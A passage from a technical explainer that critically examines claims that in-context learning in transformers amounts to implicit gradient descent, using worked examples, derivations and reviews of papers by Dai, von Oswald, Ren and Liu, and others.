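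This answers part of the objection. In the upper layers of these models, a label token's key holds the class of the input and its value holds the label, which is a proper training pair. But premise 4 requires the value to be an error signal, and these experiments found the label's identity in it. Gao and Gao call the mechanism a lookup in a memory, "with no step that resembles a gradient update". That may be slightly too strong, because a label and an error signal are the same when the initial prediction is zero, and a lookup then gives the same output as a single gradient step. Better evidence for gradient descent would be a value that shrinks when the earlier demonstrations already make the label predictable.

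### Why an update is not yet fine-tuning

Fine-tuning changes stored weights, but W_ZSL is not stored. It is a sum over the tokens of one query, and it differs between heads and layers. For the query "The whole cinema stood up and cheered", the supposed initial weights come from the words of that sentence, so a different review would give different initial weights.

W_ZSL q also equals the zero-shot result only in the first layer, and even there only if token positions don't matter. By the second layer, the query-side tokens have attended to the demonstrations, so their keys and values have changed, and so has q. W_ZSL, which is supposed to describe the model without the demonstrations, then includes part of their effect.

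The term "gradient descent" also has two meanings in this literature. Von Oswald and colleagues mean gradient descent on a small inner model, such as a linear rule, that attention fits to the data in the prompt. The gradient then has a simple formula. Dai and colleagues compare in-context learning with gradient descent on the language model itself, where the gradient depends on the whole transformer. *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) calls this second idea the strong correspondence and argues that the two uses of the term are incompatible.

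Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, also distinguish the claim that some choice of weights lets a transformer simulate gradient descent on a given task from the claim that ordinary pretraining produces such weights. They read Dai and colleagues as making the second claim, and showing that suitable weights exist is not enough evidence for it.

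### The four shared properties

Dai and colleagues support the comparison with four properties that in-context learning and fine-tuning share. For this purpose, they design a restricted kind of fine-tuning that changes only the matrices that produce keys and values. It trains on the demonstrations in the same format, taking one step on each in the order of the prompt.

- Both perform gradient descent. The algebra shows that both add a matrix to W_ZSL. That the matrix from the prompt is the result of gradient descent is premise 3 again, so this property assumes what it should support.
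- Both use the same training information. This is true, because the same examples go into both. It would be equally true of a program that looked up the most similar demonstration and copied its label.
- Both process the examples in the same causal order. On one side this comes from the causal mask, and on the other from the decision to train in that order. It doesn't follow from the algebra, since a sum of given outer products is the same in any order.
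- Both act on attention keys and values. Demonstrations can reach the query only through attention, so this half follows from the architecture. Fine-tuning could change any weight in the model, and acts on keys and values here only because of the restriction.

Blaine objects in an Alignment Forum post, *no convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation*, that the researchers had set all these properties to be the same. The objection is mostly right, because matching the conditions of two processes is not evidence that the processes are alike. The restrictions are still sensible experimental controls, and Dai and colleagues went on to measure how similar the two processes are in pretrained models.

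The fourth property also hides a difference. Let the columns of X be the vectors of the query-side tokens, and let W_K and W_V be the stored matrices that produce keys and values, so that W_ZSL = W_V XXᵀW_Kᵀ. If fine-tuning changes the stored matrices by ΔW_K and ΔW_V, multiplying out gives the change to W_ZSL:

ΔW_FT = ΔW_V XXᵀW_Kᵀ + W_V XXᵀΔW_Kᵀ + ΔW_V XXᵀΔW_Kᵀ

Every term in the fine-tuning update contains XXᵀ, so fine-tuning changes how the model processes the query's own tokens. ΔW_ICL contains no X, because the demonstrations add new tokens. The original running example has no query-side tokens, so this kind of fine-tuning leaves the output at 0 however long it runs, while the two demonstrations change it to 11.

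## Which loss the implicit step reduces

Dai and colleagues do not specify which loss their implicit gradient step reduces, and other researchers have since proposed several. Choosing between them is hard because very different losses can produce the same first step, and one attention layer takes only one step.

### The inner-product loss

The made-up loss for the update (5, 3) was −(5w₁ + 3w₂). Grouped by demonstration instead of by weight, it is −2·w₁ − 3·(w₁ + w₂), which is minus each target times the inner model's prediction for that demonstration. In general, the loss is

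L(W) = −Σᵢ vᵢᵀWkᵢ

Its gradient is −Σᵢ vᵢkᵢᵀ, so a step with learning rate η adds ηΣᵢ vᵢkᵢᵀ to the weights. This is the update from linear attention, up to the factor η, for any keys, values and starting weights.

W does not appear in the gradient, so the step is the same whether the inner model already fits the demonstrations or gets them all wrong. The loss also has no minimum, because it keeps falling as predictions grow in the direction of their targets, even after they overshoot. In the running example, the loss is −13 at the weights (2, 1), which fit both demonstrations, and −26 at (4, 2), which predict 4 and 6 instead of 2 and 3.

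### Squared error gives the same first step

For a layer with one output, the squared error on a demonstration expands to

½(w·k − v)² = ½(w·k)² − v(w·k) + ½v²

The middle term is the inner-product loss, and the last is a constant. The first term penalizes large predictions, and its gradient, (w·k)k, is zero when the prediction is zero. The two losses therefore give the same step if the inner model predicts zero on every demonstration, and different steps otherwise. Any other penalty that is flat at zero, such as the fourth power of the prediction, would also leave the first step unchanged, so infinitely many losses give the same first step.

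With a learning rate of 0.25 and weights that start at zero, the running example goes as follows. The correct output is 4.

| Steps | Inner-product loss: weights | Query output | Squared error: weights | Query output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1.25, 0.75) | 2.75 | (1.25, 0.75) | 2.75 |
| 2 | (2.5, 1.5) | 5.5 | (1.6875, 1) | 3.6875 |
| 3 | (3.75, 2.25) | 8.25 | (1.84, 1.08) | 4.00 |
| 10 | (12.5, 7.5) | 27.5 | (1.96, 1.06) | 4.09 |

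After one step, the inner model predicts 1.25 and 2 on the demonstrations. Under squared error, the second step uses the residuals, 0.75 and 1, while under the inner-product loss it uses the full targets, 2 and 3, again, so the weights grow without bound. With squared error, the weights converge to (2, 1), although the query output happens to reach 4 before they converge and then slightly overshoots.

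A single layer of linear attention with the values 0.5 and 0.75 (the targets times the learning rate) outputs 2.75. We cannot infer from this output which loss the layer reduces.

Changing the starting weights can tell the two losses apart only if we know the targets independently of the layer's output. From (0, 1), with targets 2 and 3, one squared-error step gives 4 on the query and one inner-product step gives 4.75. But if a layer outputs 4 because its values are 0.5 and 0.5, we can read those values as squared-error signals for the targets 2 and 3, after subtracting the initial predictions 0 and 1, or as an inner-product step with targets 2 and 2.

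Dherin and colleagues recover the squared-error gradient from their general update formula, but only for weights chosen by hand so that the layer computes an initial prediction minus the label. Other weights would not give that gradient.

### Cross-entropy does too

Language models choose among words, so a classification loss might seem more natural than squared error. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh, 2025) derives the gradient step for cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct class. The inner model produces a score for each of C classes, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The target yᵢ is a vector with a 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. If the weights start at zero, every class has probability 1/C, and the error signal is proportional to yᵢ minus a vector whose entries are all 1/C.

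The subtracted part changes every class score by the same amount, which doesn't affect the softmax output. The remaining part is the sum of yᵢ(xᵢ·q), which is linear attention with the labels as values. Suppose the demonstrations in the running example are labeled with classes A and B instead of numbers. Attention to the labels gives A a score of 1 and B a score of 3. A cross-entropy step with a learning rate of 1 gives them scores of −1 and 1. The gap is 2 in both cases, so B's probability is about 0.88.

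Dragutinović and colleagues also trained attention layers on artificial classification tasks and report that the trained layers behave like the gradient steps they derived. For linear attention, this comparison cannot favor cross-entropy over the inner-product loss, because one step on either gives the same probabilities. Their derivation also assumes that the inner model starts at zero, which they justify by saying that it has no prior knowledge of the classes. This is reasonable for arbitrary classes, but less so for classifying film reviews, where a language model already has a good guess before it sees any demonstrations.

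### A loss for softmax attention

Ren and Liu looked for a loss that would cover softmax attention without special assumptions about the task or the trained weights. They use the fact that exp(k·q) is itself a dot product, φ(k)·φ(q), in a larger space of features. Their inner model applies a matrix W to the features of a key, and its loss is

L(W) = −(1/ηD) Σᵢ vᵢᵀWφ(kᵢ)

where D is the softmax denominator. This is the inner-product loss again, with features in place of keys and an extra factor. If W starts at the weights that the query-side tokens supply, one gradient step reproduces the output of softmax attention exactly.

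The target for each token is its own value vector. Ren and Liu compare this to contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar representations to two altered versions of the same item, such as two crops of one photograph. Here the two versions are the token's key and its value, and the step moves the prediction made from the key towards the value. Unlike most contrastive methods, this loss does not also push different items apart.

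Nothing in the loss refers to the demonstrations' labels as such, so a lower loss need not mean a better answer to the query.

Ren and Liu describe D as a constant, but in their proof it is a sum of terms exp(k·q), so it changes with the query. In the running example, D is about 22.8 for the query (1, 2) and about 411 for (2, 4). This makes the effective learning rate about 18 times lower for the second query, even though the training data are the same. In ordinary training, the learning rate cannot depend on the test input, because training finishes before that input arrives.

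They also point out that the loss does not stop W from growing without limit, and they propose adding a penalty of (α/2η) times the sum of the squared entries of W. With ordinary keys and no softmax denominator, the penalized loss is smallest when W equals the attention update divided by α. In the running example, this is (5, 3)/α, which does not equal (2, 1) for any α. In the attention layer, the penalty multiplies the contribution of the query-side tokens by 1 − α.

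The repair did not consistently help, although one would expect it to if attention worked by reducing this loss. In a synthetic regression task, a positive α led to worse final results, while a negative α, which rewards large weights instead of penalizing them, made training faster. Ren and Liu then fine-tuned BERT, an older language model, on four language tasks. The best α was negative on two tasks and positive on one, and on the fourth no value they tried beat the unmodified model. They acknowledge that the regression result goes against the purpose of the penalty, and suggest that the change may instead help by preserving information in the attention matrix.

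In an appendix, they argue that the inner-product loss can still recover the correct linear rule if W may not be longer than that rule. This is true when the inputs are spread evenly in all directions, but not in general. In the running example, both inputs have a 1 in their first entry, so they are far from evenly spread. Among weights no longer than (2, 1), the inner-product loss is lowest at about (1.92, 1.15), which gives 4.22 on the query.

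### Scores instead of targets

*In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2026) studies prompts that contain no correct answers. Each prompt lists several earlier outputs for the same task with their numerical scores, then asks for an output with a higher score. The proposed objective is the expected score of the model's outputs, so the loss is the negative of this expected score. The REINFORCE algorithm, a standard way to estimate the gradient, changes the log-probability of each sampled output in proportion to its score minus a baseline, usually the average score.

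In their construction, the key and query matrices pick out only the score, so that kᵢ·q = rᵢ. The value is a vector yᵢ that represents the output text. Linear attention then adds

(η/N) Σᵢ rᵢyᵢ

to the hidden state, the vector from which the model predicts its next output. N is the number of scored outputs. The update changes this vector and not a weight matrix, so it is a different kind of implicit step from the one Dai and colleagues describe.

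The match with REINFORCE is exact only if the attention is linear, the scores have their average subtracted, and the matrix that turns the hidden state into output scores is the identity. Suppose two outputs have scores of 61 and 78. After subtraction, these become −8.5 and 8.5, so REINFORCE moves the hidden state away from the first output and towards the second. Without the subtraction, attention moves it towards both. Softmax attention in the same construction also moves it towards both, because its weights are always positive. Kaneko and Baldwin accept this and call the general result a structural analogy.

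They tested five models with 4 to 70 billion weights, using prompts that contained eight outputs and their raw scores. The correlation between an output's score and the change in its log-probability ranged from 0.44 to 0.74, and it fell to about zero when they shuffled the scores. Halving the contribution of the attention heads most sensitive to the scores weakened the correlation by 31% to 42%, compared with at most 4% for random heads. They also took an actual REINFORCE step on the same outputs. The resulting log-probability changes had a cosine similarity above 0.45 with the changes from prompting in every comparison, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 no relation.

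These experiments are good evidence that the models use the scores, but weaker evidence for policy gradient in particular. The prompt asks for a higher score, so any process that followed the instruction would probably favor high-scoring outputs. A comparison with another objective, such as imitating the best output, could have helped separate the explanations, but the paper reports none.

### When is the claim empty?

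Any update fits some loss chosen after the fact, and fixing the loss in advance does not fully solve this problem. Shoji, Suzuki and Kozachkov (2024), in *Is All Learning (Natural) Gradient Descent?*, prove that a wide class of learning rules that improve a measure of performance can be rewritten as natural gradient descent, in which a positive definite matrix multiplies the gradient before each step. Such a matrix can stretch a vector or turn it, but only by less than 90 degrees. Their setting includes in-context learning, with a network's layers in place of time steps.

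Suppose that attention in the running example ignored the demonstrations and always guessed the rule (1, 0). This reduces the total squared error from 6.5 to 2.5, so it is an improvement. The downhill direction from zero is (5, 3), and

```
  2   −3       5         1
           ×        =
 −3    5       3         0
```

The matrix is positive definite, so even the guess counts as a step of natural gradient descent on squared error. The random value matrix in the earlier test gave the update (−3, 4), which raises the error to 14.5. No positive definite matrix can turn (5, 3) into (−3, 4), because the two vectors are more than 90 degrees apart. Fixing the loss therefore rules out updates that increase it. Requiring the same matrix for every prompt rules out far more, because a matrix that fits one prompt by chance will usually fail on the next.

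For the claim to explain something about a model, a researcher should also identify the targets in the prompt and find a measurement that another plausible loss would predict incorrectly. Ren and Liu name both the loss and the targets, but their equivalence holds for any trained weights and any prompt, so no output of the layer could contradict it. Kaneko and Baldwin's proposal could at least have failed, because the scores in their experiments are visible in the prompt and shuffling them might have had no effect.

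Even a loss that the designers write into the model can be uninformative. In a test-time training layer, a small inner network takes actual gradient steps on its keys and values while the model reads. In *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention*, Liu, Elflein and colleagues (2026) reversed the sign of these steps, so that the inner network increased its loss, and retrained the models from scratch. A language model's perplexity (a measure of prediction error) improved slightly from 16.43 to 16.19, and an image classifier's accuracy rose from 79.3% to 79.6%.

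Liu and colleagues explain that the outer training can absorb the sign into the values. Both designs they tested use an inner-product loss, for which this explanation is exact. Gradient ascent with the values −2 and −3 gives the same update, (5, 3), as gradient descent with 2 and 3. Under squared error, reversing the values offsets the change of sign only for the first step. In the running example with a rate of 0.25, two steps of ascent with the reversed values give 7.31 on the query, whereas two steps of descent with the original values give 3.69. The result is therefore good evidence that the sign of an inner-product loss doesn't matter when the values are free to change, but it does not show that the same holds for squared error.

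Liu and colleagues also ran trained models with more inner steps than they used in training. The inner loss fell, but the models performed worse, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the mismatch with training. An unbounded loss could also hurt performance. In the table above, the inner-product loss falls from −8.5 to −17 to −25.5 over three steps, while the query output grows from 2.75 to 5.5 to 8.25.

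### How depth can identify the loss

A second layer can reveal differences between losses that a single layer cannot. If both layers perform squared-error steps in the running example, the second must attend to the remaining errors, 0.75 and 1, rather than the original labels. The first layer can produce these errors by subtracting its predictions from the labels stored in the demonstration tokens. The second layer then adds 0.25·(0.75·1 + 1·3) = 0.9375 to the earlier 2.75, giving 3.6875. Researchers can look for these remaining errors inside a trained model.

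*Can Looped Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent for In-context Learning?* (Gatmiry, Saunshi and colleagues, 2024) proves that training can lead to this solution. The paper studies a looped transformer, which applies the same layer several times, with linear attention and no feed-forward blocks. Each prompt contains noise-free examples of a new random linear rule, with Gaussian inputs. With the weights that minimize the average error on the queries, each loop performs one step of preconditioned gradient descent on squared error. The preconditioner, the matrix that multiplies the gradient, is close to the inverse of the inputs' covariance matrix, which compensates for inputs that vary more in some directions than in others.

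However, the set-up partly determines this answer. Gatmiry and colleagues train a matrix A inside the attention scores and a vector u that mixes the inputs into the labels, and fix all other weights. When u is zero, the loop performs preconditioned gradient descent on squared error for any A. Training therefore has to bring u to zero and find a good A, but it does not select from all possible losses. The theorem also assumes very long prompts, with more than a million demonstrations for two loops and inputs with two entries.

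*Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* (2025) points out another weakness, which is that the error bound from Gatmiry and colleagues is worse than what a single gradient step already achieves. It also proves the stronger result that, in this setting, the best looped model with two or more loops has strictly lower error than the best one-layer model as prompts grow. The inner-product loss could not produce this result because its gradient never changes. Two steps on it are therefore the same as one step of twice the length, which a one-layer model could take by itself.

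## A construction that performs a gradient step, and whether training finds it

Dai and colleagues looked for a gradient step in attention as it is, whereas von Oswald and colleagues first fixed a loss, squared error on the demonstrations, and then chose attention matrices that take one gradient step on it. Because they fixed the loss in advance, the objection that every matrix is a gradient step on some loss does not apply. The construction shows only that suitable weights exist, so they also trained small models to see whether training produces the same matrices.

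### The construction

Each demonstration is a single token that holds an input and its label, eᵢ = (xᵢ, yᵢ). The construction, Proposition 1 in the paper, concerns one head of linear attention. Besides the usual three matrices, it uses a projection matrix P, which multiplies the summed values before the residual connection adds them to the token. If I is an identity matrix, W₀ the initial weights of the inner model and N the number of demonstrations, the matrices are

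```
W_K = W_Q =   I   0       W_V =   0    0       P = (η/N) · I
              0   0               W₀  −I
```

We can follow any token j through the layer:

1. The key of demonstration i is (xᵢ, 0) and the query vector of token j is (xⱼ, 0), so their dot product is xᵢ·xⱼ. The labels play no part in the comparison.
2. The value of demonstration i is (0, W₀xᵢ − yᵢ). Its lower part is the error that the initial weights make on that demonstration.
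3. Attention sums the values with the dot products as weights, and P multiplies the sum by η/N. This gives (η/N) Σᵢ (W₀xᵢ − yᵢ)(xᵢ·xⱼ) in the lower part and 0 in the upper part.
4. One gradient step on the squared error, averaged over the demonstrations, changes the weights by ΔW = −(η/N) Σᵢ (W₀xᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢᵀ. The result of item 3 is therefore −ΔWxⱼ.
5. The residual connection adds this to the token, so xⱼ stays the same and yⱼ becomes yⱼ − ΔWxⱼ.

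The layer thus changes the labels, whereas ordinary training would change the weights. Both changes give the same loss, because the error of the old weights on the new label, W₀xⱼ − (yⱼ − ΔWxⱼ), equals the error of the new weights on the old label, (W₀ + ΔW)xⱼ − yⱼ.

The query token starts as (q, −W₀q), with the negative of the initial prediction in place of a label. The layer changes the second entry to −(W₀ + ΔW)q, and multiplying this by −1 gives the prediction after the gradient step.

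In the running example N is 2. With η = 0.5, the factor η/N is the 0.25 of the earlier table, and the label entries change as follows:

| Token | W₀ = (0, 0): before | After | W₀ = (0, 1): before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), label 2 | 2 | 0.75 | 2 | 1 |
| (1, 1), label 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Query (1, 2) | 0 | −2.75 | −2 | −4 |

Reversing the sign of the query's entry gives 2.75 and 4, the results of one gradient step on the squared error from each starting point. When W₀ is zero, the demonstration tokens end up containing the remaining errors.

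### Initial weights, step size and scale

In Dai and colleagues' argument, the initial weights came from the query's own tokens, and the demonstration values could not be errors relative to those weights. In this construction, the initial weights W₀ are part of the stored value matrix, so the values are prediction errors with the sign reversed, but this requires W₀ to be the same for every prompt.

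The construction also excludes the query token from the keys and values. Including it would add a term that makes the output nonlinear in q. The exclusion is unnecessary if W₀ is zero, because the query's label entry, and therefore its value, is then 0. Von Oswald and colleagues report that their trained layers met this condition when training started from small weights.

The step size is a stored weight too. Training can set it to whatever works best on average over the training tasks, but the layer cannot adjust it to a particular prompt.

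Many other matrices produce the same output. The output depends only on the products PW_V and W_KᵀW_Q, and it stays the same if we multiply one product by a nonzero number and divide the other by it. We can also change the basis of the keys if we make a compensating change to the queries. For instance, doubling the keys in the running example to (2, 0) and (2, 2) and halving the query vector to (0.5, 1) leaves the dot products at 1 and 3. To look for the construction in a trained model, we therefore need to compare the products, after correcting for scale.

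### What a single trained layer learns

For their main experiment, von Oswald and colleagues generated prompts from random linear rules with ten coefficients. Each prompt had ten noiseless demonstrations, with input entries drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, and a query whose label entry was set to 0. They trained one layer of linear attention to reduce the squared error on the query, using 2,048 new tasks at every training step. The training objective contained no term for imitating gradient descent.

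As a control, they built a second layer from the constructed matrices with W₀ = 0 and searched for its best learning rate. They compared the two layers on 10,000 tasks, measuring the difference between their predictions and the cosine similarity of their sensitivities, which are the derivatives of the prediction with respect to the entries of the query. Because the prediction is linear in the query, the sensitivities are the weights of the inner model, so their cosine similarity compares the rules that the two layers compute from a prompt. After training, the losses were the same and the similarity was close to 1.

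Different matrices could still give similar outputs on these tasks, so the researchers corrected the trained matrix products for scale and averaged them, entry by entry, with the constructed ones. The averaged layer had the same loss as the trained and constructed layers. This is strong evidence that the two layers work the same way, since averaging the weights of two networks that work differently usually produces a worse network. The trained and constructed products also look alike when plotted.

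They also tested inputs outside the training range, where both layers' loss rose steeply and by the same amount. The running example shows why a gradient step fails on such inputs. If all inputs double and the rule remains (2, 1), the labels become 4 and 6, the query becomes (2, 4) and the correct answer is 8. A step with the factor 0.25 now gives the weights (5, 3) and the output 22. With the original inputs, the same step gave 2.75 instead of 4. A layer that solved for the rule itself would still output 8, so the matching rise in loss is better evidence for gradient descent than the layers' similar success within the training range.

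A linear inner model limits what the layer can learn from a prompt. The paper's Proposition 2 extends the construction by placing a feed-forward block before attention, so that the gradient step trains a linear model on the features the block computes. On sine curves, a trained transformer of this kind closely matched a network whose features the researchers had trained so that one gradient step on the final layer would work well.

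### When inputs and labels are separate tokens

Language models read inputs and labels in separate tokens, so von Oswald and colleagues also studied prompts that alternate between them. Proposition 3 gives matrices for a first layer that uses the position code in each token to copy every label into the input token before it. A second layer can then perform the gradient step.

Von Oswald and colleagues trained two attention layers on such prompts. The trained model matched the loss of one gradient step, not two, which fits the idea that the first layer is used for copying. Training took about ten times as long as with combined tokens, and the time varied a lot between runs. Shortly before the loss fell to the level of a gradient step, the first layer's output at an input token became sensitive to the neighboring token but not to the others. They call these findings preliminary. The sensitivities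 are direct evidence of copying, but the evidence for a gradient step in the second layer is mainly the matching loss.

Proposition 3 holds for linear attention as well as softmax attention, so a fully linear solution exists, but the researchers' training succeeded only with softmax in the first layer. The copying step also moves information backward, from a label to the input before it, which a causal mask would block. In a language model, the information has to move forward, from the input to the label token, as in the circuits that Gao and Gao found.

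### Why one step is the best that one layer can do

Three groups, working independently in 2023, proved that a gradient step is the best solution for one layer of linear attention. Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023), in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*, assume that the inputs and the coefficients of the rules come from standard Gaussian distributions, in which all directions have equal variance (isotropic data), and that the labels contain Gaussian noise. The layer with the lowest possible average error then outputs

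η Σᵢ yᵢ(xᵢ·q)

which is one squared-error step from zero.

For data of this kind, the best prediction comes from ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights. Ridge regression requires the inverse of a matrix, but linear attention can only multiply and add entries of its tokens. The proof first shows that the layer's average error is a constant plus the average squared distance between its inner weights and the ridge solution. It then uses the symmetry of the data, since rotating all inputs or reversing the signs of all labels gives an equally likely prompt. As a result, replacing the ridge solution with the gradient step η Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ changes the average error of every layer by the same constant. The layer can produce the gradient step exactly, so its error is lowest when it does so.

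Mahankali and colleagues also prove that the optimal layer still takes one step of gradient descent on *linear* regression when the true rule is nonlinear, such as a random neural network, provided that the family of rules has the same symmetries. Only the learning rate may differ. They attribute this to the limits of the architecture, which suggests that gradient descent is optimal here because the layer can compute little else, not because the method suits the task.

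A single step is also not very accurate. In *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, Ahn, Cheng and colleagues derive the best step for noise-free labels. For isotropic inputs with d entries and a loss averaged over n demonstrations, the best η is n/(n + d + 1). The remaining error works out to (d + 1)/(n + d + 1) of the error from always guessing zero. With ten entries and ten demonstrations, this is 11/21, or about 52%, although ten such demonstrations determine the rule exactly. With 100 demonstrations, it is about 10%.

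The loss is not convex, so training could get stuck away from the optimum. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (Zhang, Frei and Bartlett, 2023) proved that, from a suitable random start, gradient flow (gradient descent in infinitely small steps) on the average loss over all possible prompts converges to the optimum.

### Inputs with unequal variances

Plain gradient descent does badly when some entries of the input vary more than others. Zhang and colleagues show that with many demonstrations, one step from zero leads to roughly the input covariance matrix times the true coefficients. Suppose the first entry has variance 4, the second has variance 1, and the true coefficients are (2, 1). The step then leads towards (8, 1), and no single learning rate can turn this into (2, 1). A preconditioner that divides the first entry of the gradient by 4 gives exactly (2, 1).

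The best single layer learns such a preconditioner. Mahankali and colleagues obtain the exact inverse of the covariance matrix, up to the learning rate, but under the special assumption that the coefficients vary less in the directions where the inputs vary more. Ahn and colleagues keep the coefficients isotropic. In a direction with variance λ, their preconditioner multiplies the gradient by

1 / (λ(n + 1)/n + s/n)

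where s is the sum of the variances in all directions. For variances of 4 and 1, the multipliers are:

| Demonstrations | Direction with variance 4 | Direction with variance 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Very many | 0.25 | 1 |

With few demonstrations, the steps are shorter and correct less for the difference in variance, because a small sample gives little information about the true rule. In deeper models, the best preconditioner may do more than stretch the gradient. *Context Collapse* (Ott, 2025) found that for two-entry inputs and two layers with shared weights, the best preconditioner also rotates the gradient when a prompt has at least 15 demonstrations.

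The preconditioner is part of the stored weights, so it reflects the training inputs rather than the inputs in the current prompt. Suppose a layer trained on inputs with variances 4 and 1 receives a long prompt whose inputs both have variance 1. It still divides the first entry by 4, so it estimates the rule (2, 1) as (0.5, 1) and outputs 2.5 on the query (1, 2), where the correct answer is 4. Zhang and colleagues prove that the trained layer tolerates several kinds of change between training and use, but not this one, which they call covariate shift. In their analysis, training on prompts with many different covariances did not fix this, because one fixed matrix cannot suit them all. Larger transformers with nonlinear parts were more robust in their experiments, especially after training on varied inputs, so they must do something that a single fixed gradient step cannot.

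### Tasks that do not center on zero

All these theorems assume that the coefficients of the rules average zero, so zero is the natural starting point for the inner model. A language model often has a better starting point, as with the film reviews.

Proposition 1 allows any starting point W₀, but W₀ has to appear in both the value matrix and the query's label entry. With W₀ = (0, 1), attention in the running example adds 2 to the prediction, moving it from 2 to 4. If the query's label entry is 0 instead, the same attention moves the prediction from 0 to 2. Setting W₀ to zero in both places would give 2.75, so a prediction of 2 is not the correct result for either starting point.

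Xie, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Initialization Determines Whether In-Context Learning Is Gradient Descent*, tested this case with ten-entry inputs and ten demonstrations. When the average rule was nonzero and the query's entry was zero, the trained layer did worse than one gradient step from the average rule. The gap grew in proportion to the squared length of the average rule. Adding heads helped until there were about 11, one more than the number of input entries, but did not close the gap. The paper proves that heads beyond this number cannot lower the best achievable error.

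They then let training choose an initial guess for the query, as a linear function of its input. With this addition, a single head matched the gradient step for every average rule they tried. They prove that, in the limit of very long prompts, the matching weights are a stationary point, where the gradient of the training loss is zero. They only conjecture that these weights are also the best possible.

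Xie and colleagues present the gap as a fundamental limit. Their theorem, for unlimited demonstrations, states that if the average rule is not zero, no non-trivial weights are a stationary point without the trained guess. This does not appear to hold as stated. With isotropic inputs, no noise and unlimited demonstrations, a step from zero with η = 1 recovers every rule exactly, even if the average rule is not zero. The loss is then at its minimum of zero, so the gradient must also be zero. For layers that take plain steps, the extra error from starting at zero is (d + 1)/(n + d + 1) times the squared length of the average rule. This agrees with the growth in their experiments, where the factor is 11/21. With 1,000 demonstrations the factor would be about 1%. Initialization therefore matters mostly for short prompts, though few-shot prompts are usually short.

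Initial guesses also reduced the error of two language models, with 7 and 8 billion weights, in rating the similarity of two sentences after ten labelled examples. A small separate model supplied a guess for every pair of sentences. But the guesses contained useful information about the answers, which could help any kind of learner, so the result is weak evidence about whether the models perform gradient descent.

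### Solvable models of 2026

Zhang and colleagues' convergence proof assumes infinitely many training tasks. Bai and Huang (2026), in *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning*, study the case of finitely many. They fix the value matrix and merge the key and query matrices into one, which makes the prediction linear in the trained weights. Training the layer is then a linear regression, and they can write down the layer's weights at every moment of training.

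For inputs with D entries, D(D + 1) weights affect the prediction, or 110 when D is 10. With fewer than D(D + 1) training tasks, the data don't determine some combinations of the weights, so the layer can fit every training task without learning a method that works on new ones. With long prompts, the ideal solution is the identity matrix times a constant, which is again a gradient step from zero. Von Oswald and colleagues also found that the result depends on the number of training tasks. When they trained repeatedly on the same 128 tasks, the layer did not match gradient descent, but with more than 2,048 tasks it matched almost perfectly. Their layer has more trainable weights, so the threshold of 110 does not directly apply to it.

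*Self-Attention as a Covariance Readout* (2026) extends the one-step result to a head with softmax. For hand-picked matrices and an infinitely long prompt, the output points in the same direction as one gradient step from zero on the average squared error. The paper concludes that a softmax head "is a single step of population gradient descent", but the output is also scaled by a factor that depends on the query. If the label is a single number, as in the running example, pointing in the same direction means only that the two have the same sign.

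### Are these layers mesa-optimizers?

Von Oswald and colleagues write that trained transformers become "mesa-optimizers", a term Hubinger and colleagues introduced in 2019 for a trained model that is itself an optimizer. AI safety researchers often use the term to discuss the danger that such a model pursues a different objective from the one its developers trained it on. Von Oswald and colleagues use it more narrowly, for a network that fits an inner model by gradient descent during its forward pass, without suggesting that its goals conflict with its developers' goals.

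The single-layer results only partly support even this narrower meaning. The trained layer starts from zero, so it never has to compute an error, and a single pass is not enough to identify which loss the layer reduces.

A further experiment gives better support. The researchers trained the layer for a single pass, then applied it repeatedly. With unscaled updates, its predictions soon diverged, as did those of gradient descent with the same step size. When the researchers scaled both updates by 0.75, both losses fell steadily over 50 passes. From the second pass on, the demonstration tokens hold remaining errors instead of labels, so the layer, like an optimizer, keeps correcting the inner model.

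However, this behavior depends on the designers' choice to read the prediction from the query token with its sign reversed. Without that reversal, a layer could reach the same loss in one pass by reversing the sign of its values, but it would then add to the labels where it now subtracts. Its second pass would overshoot, as in the earlier example of gradient ascent with reversed values. Because the two layers have the same loss after one pass, training for one pass does not by itself produce a method that improves with repetition.

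The training data also limit the conclusion. Shen and colleagues object that such experiments train models expressly to learn from demonstrations, whereas language models train on ordinary text. Every prompt in von Oswald and colleagues' training set was a small regression problem with its inputs and labels marked, and the model could reduce its error only by using them. Von Oswald and colleagues expect their findings on linear attention to explain only a limited part of in-context learning, and they leave open the possibility that other mechanisms also produce it.

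## What softmax and normalization break

Dai and colleagues assume linear attention when they derive a weight update from a prompt, as do von Oswald and colleagues when they construct a gradient step. Softmax attention adds an exponential and a division, which break the identity in different ways, so it helps to add them one at a time.

### Two separate failures

The table shows the results of four kinds of attention on the running example. The first two columns give the output for the two demonstrations alone. The last two show how much the extra query-side token, which has key (0, 1) and value 1, contributes to the output for the query (1, 2) before and after the demonstrations are added to the prompt.

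| Attention | Query (1, 2) | Query (2, 4) | Extra token, no demonstrations | Extra token, with demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 11 | 22 | 2 | 2 |
| Exponential, no division | 65.7 | 1,225 | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| Raw scores, with division | 2.75 | 2.75 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Softmax | 2.88 | 2.98 | 1 | 0.24 |

The first failure is that softmax attention is not linear in the query. Any matrix that gives 2.88 on (1, 2) must give 5.76 on (2, 4), but softmax gives 2.98. A matrix such as (0.576, 1.152) gives the right output for one query, but the next query needs a different matrix, whereas fine-tuning changes the weights once for all queries. Adding a constant to the matrix's output doesn't help, because the output would still rise by the same amount from (0, 0) to (1, 2) as from (1, 2) to (2, 4). Softmax outputs the plain average, 2.5, on a query of zeros, so its output rises by 0.38 over the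 first step and by only 0.10 over the second.

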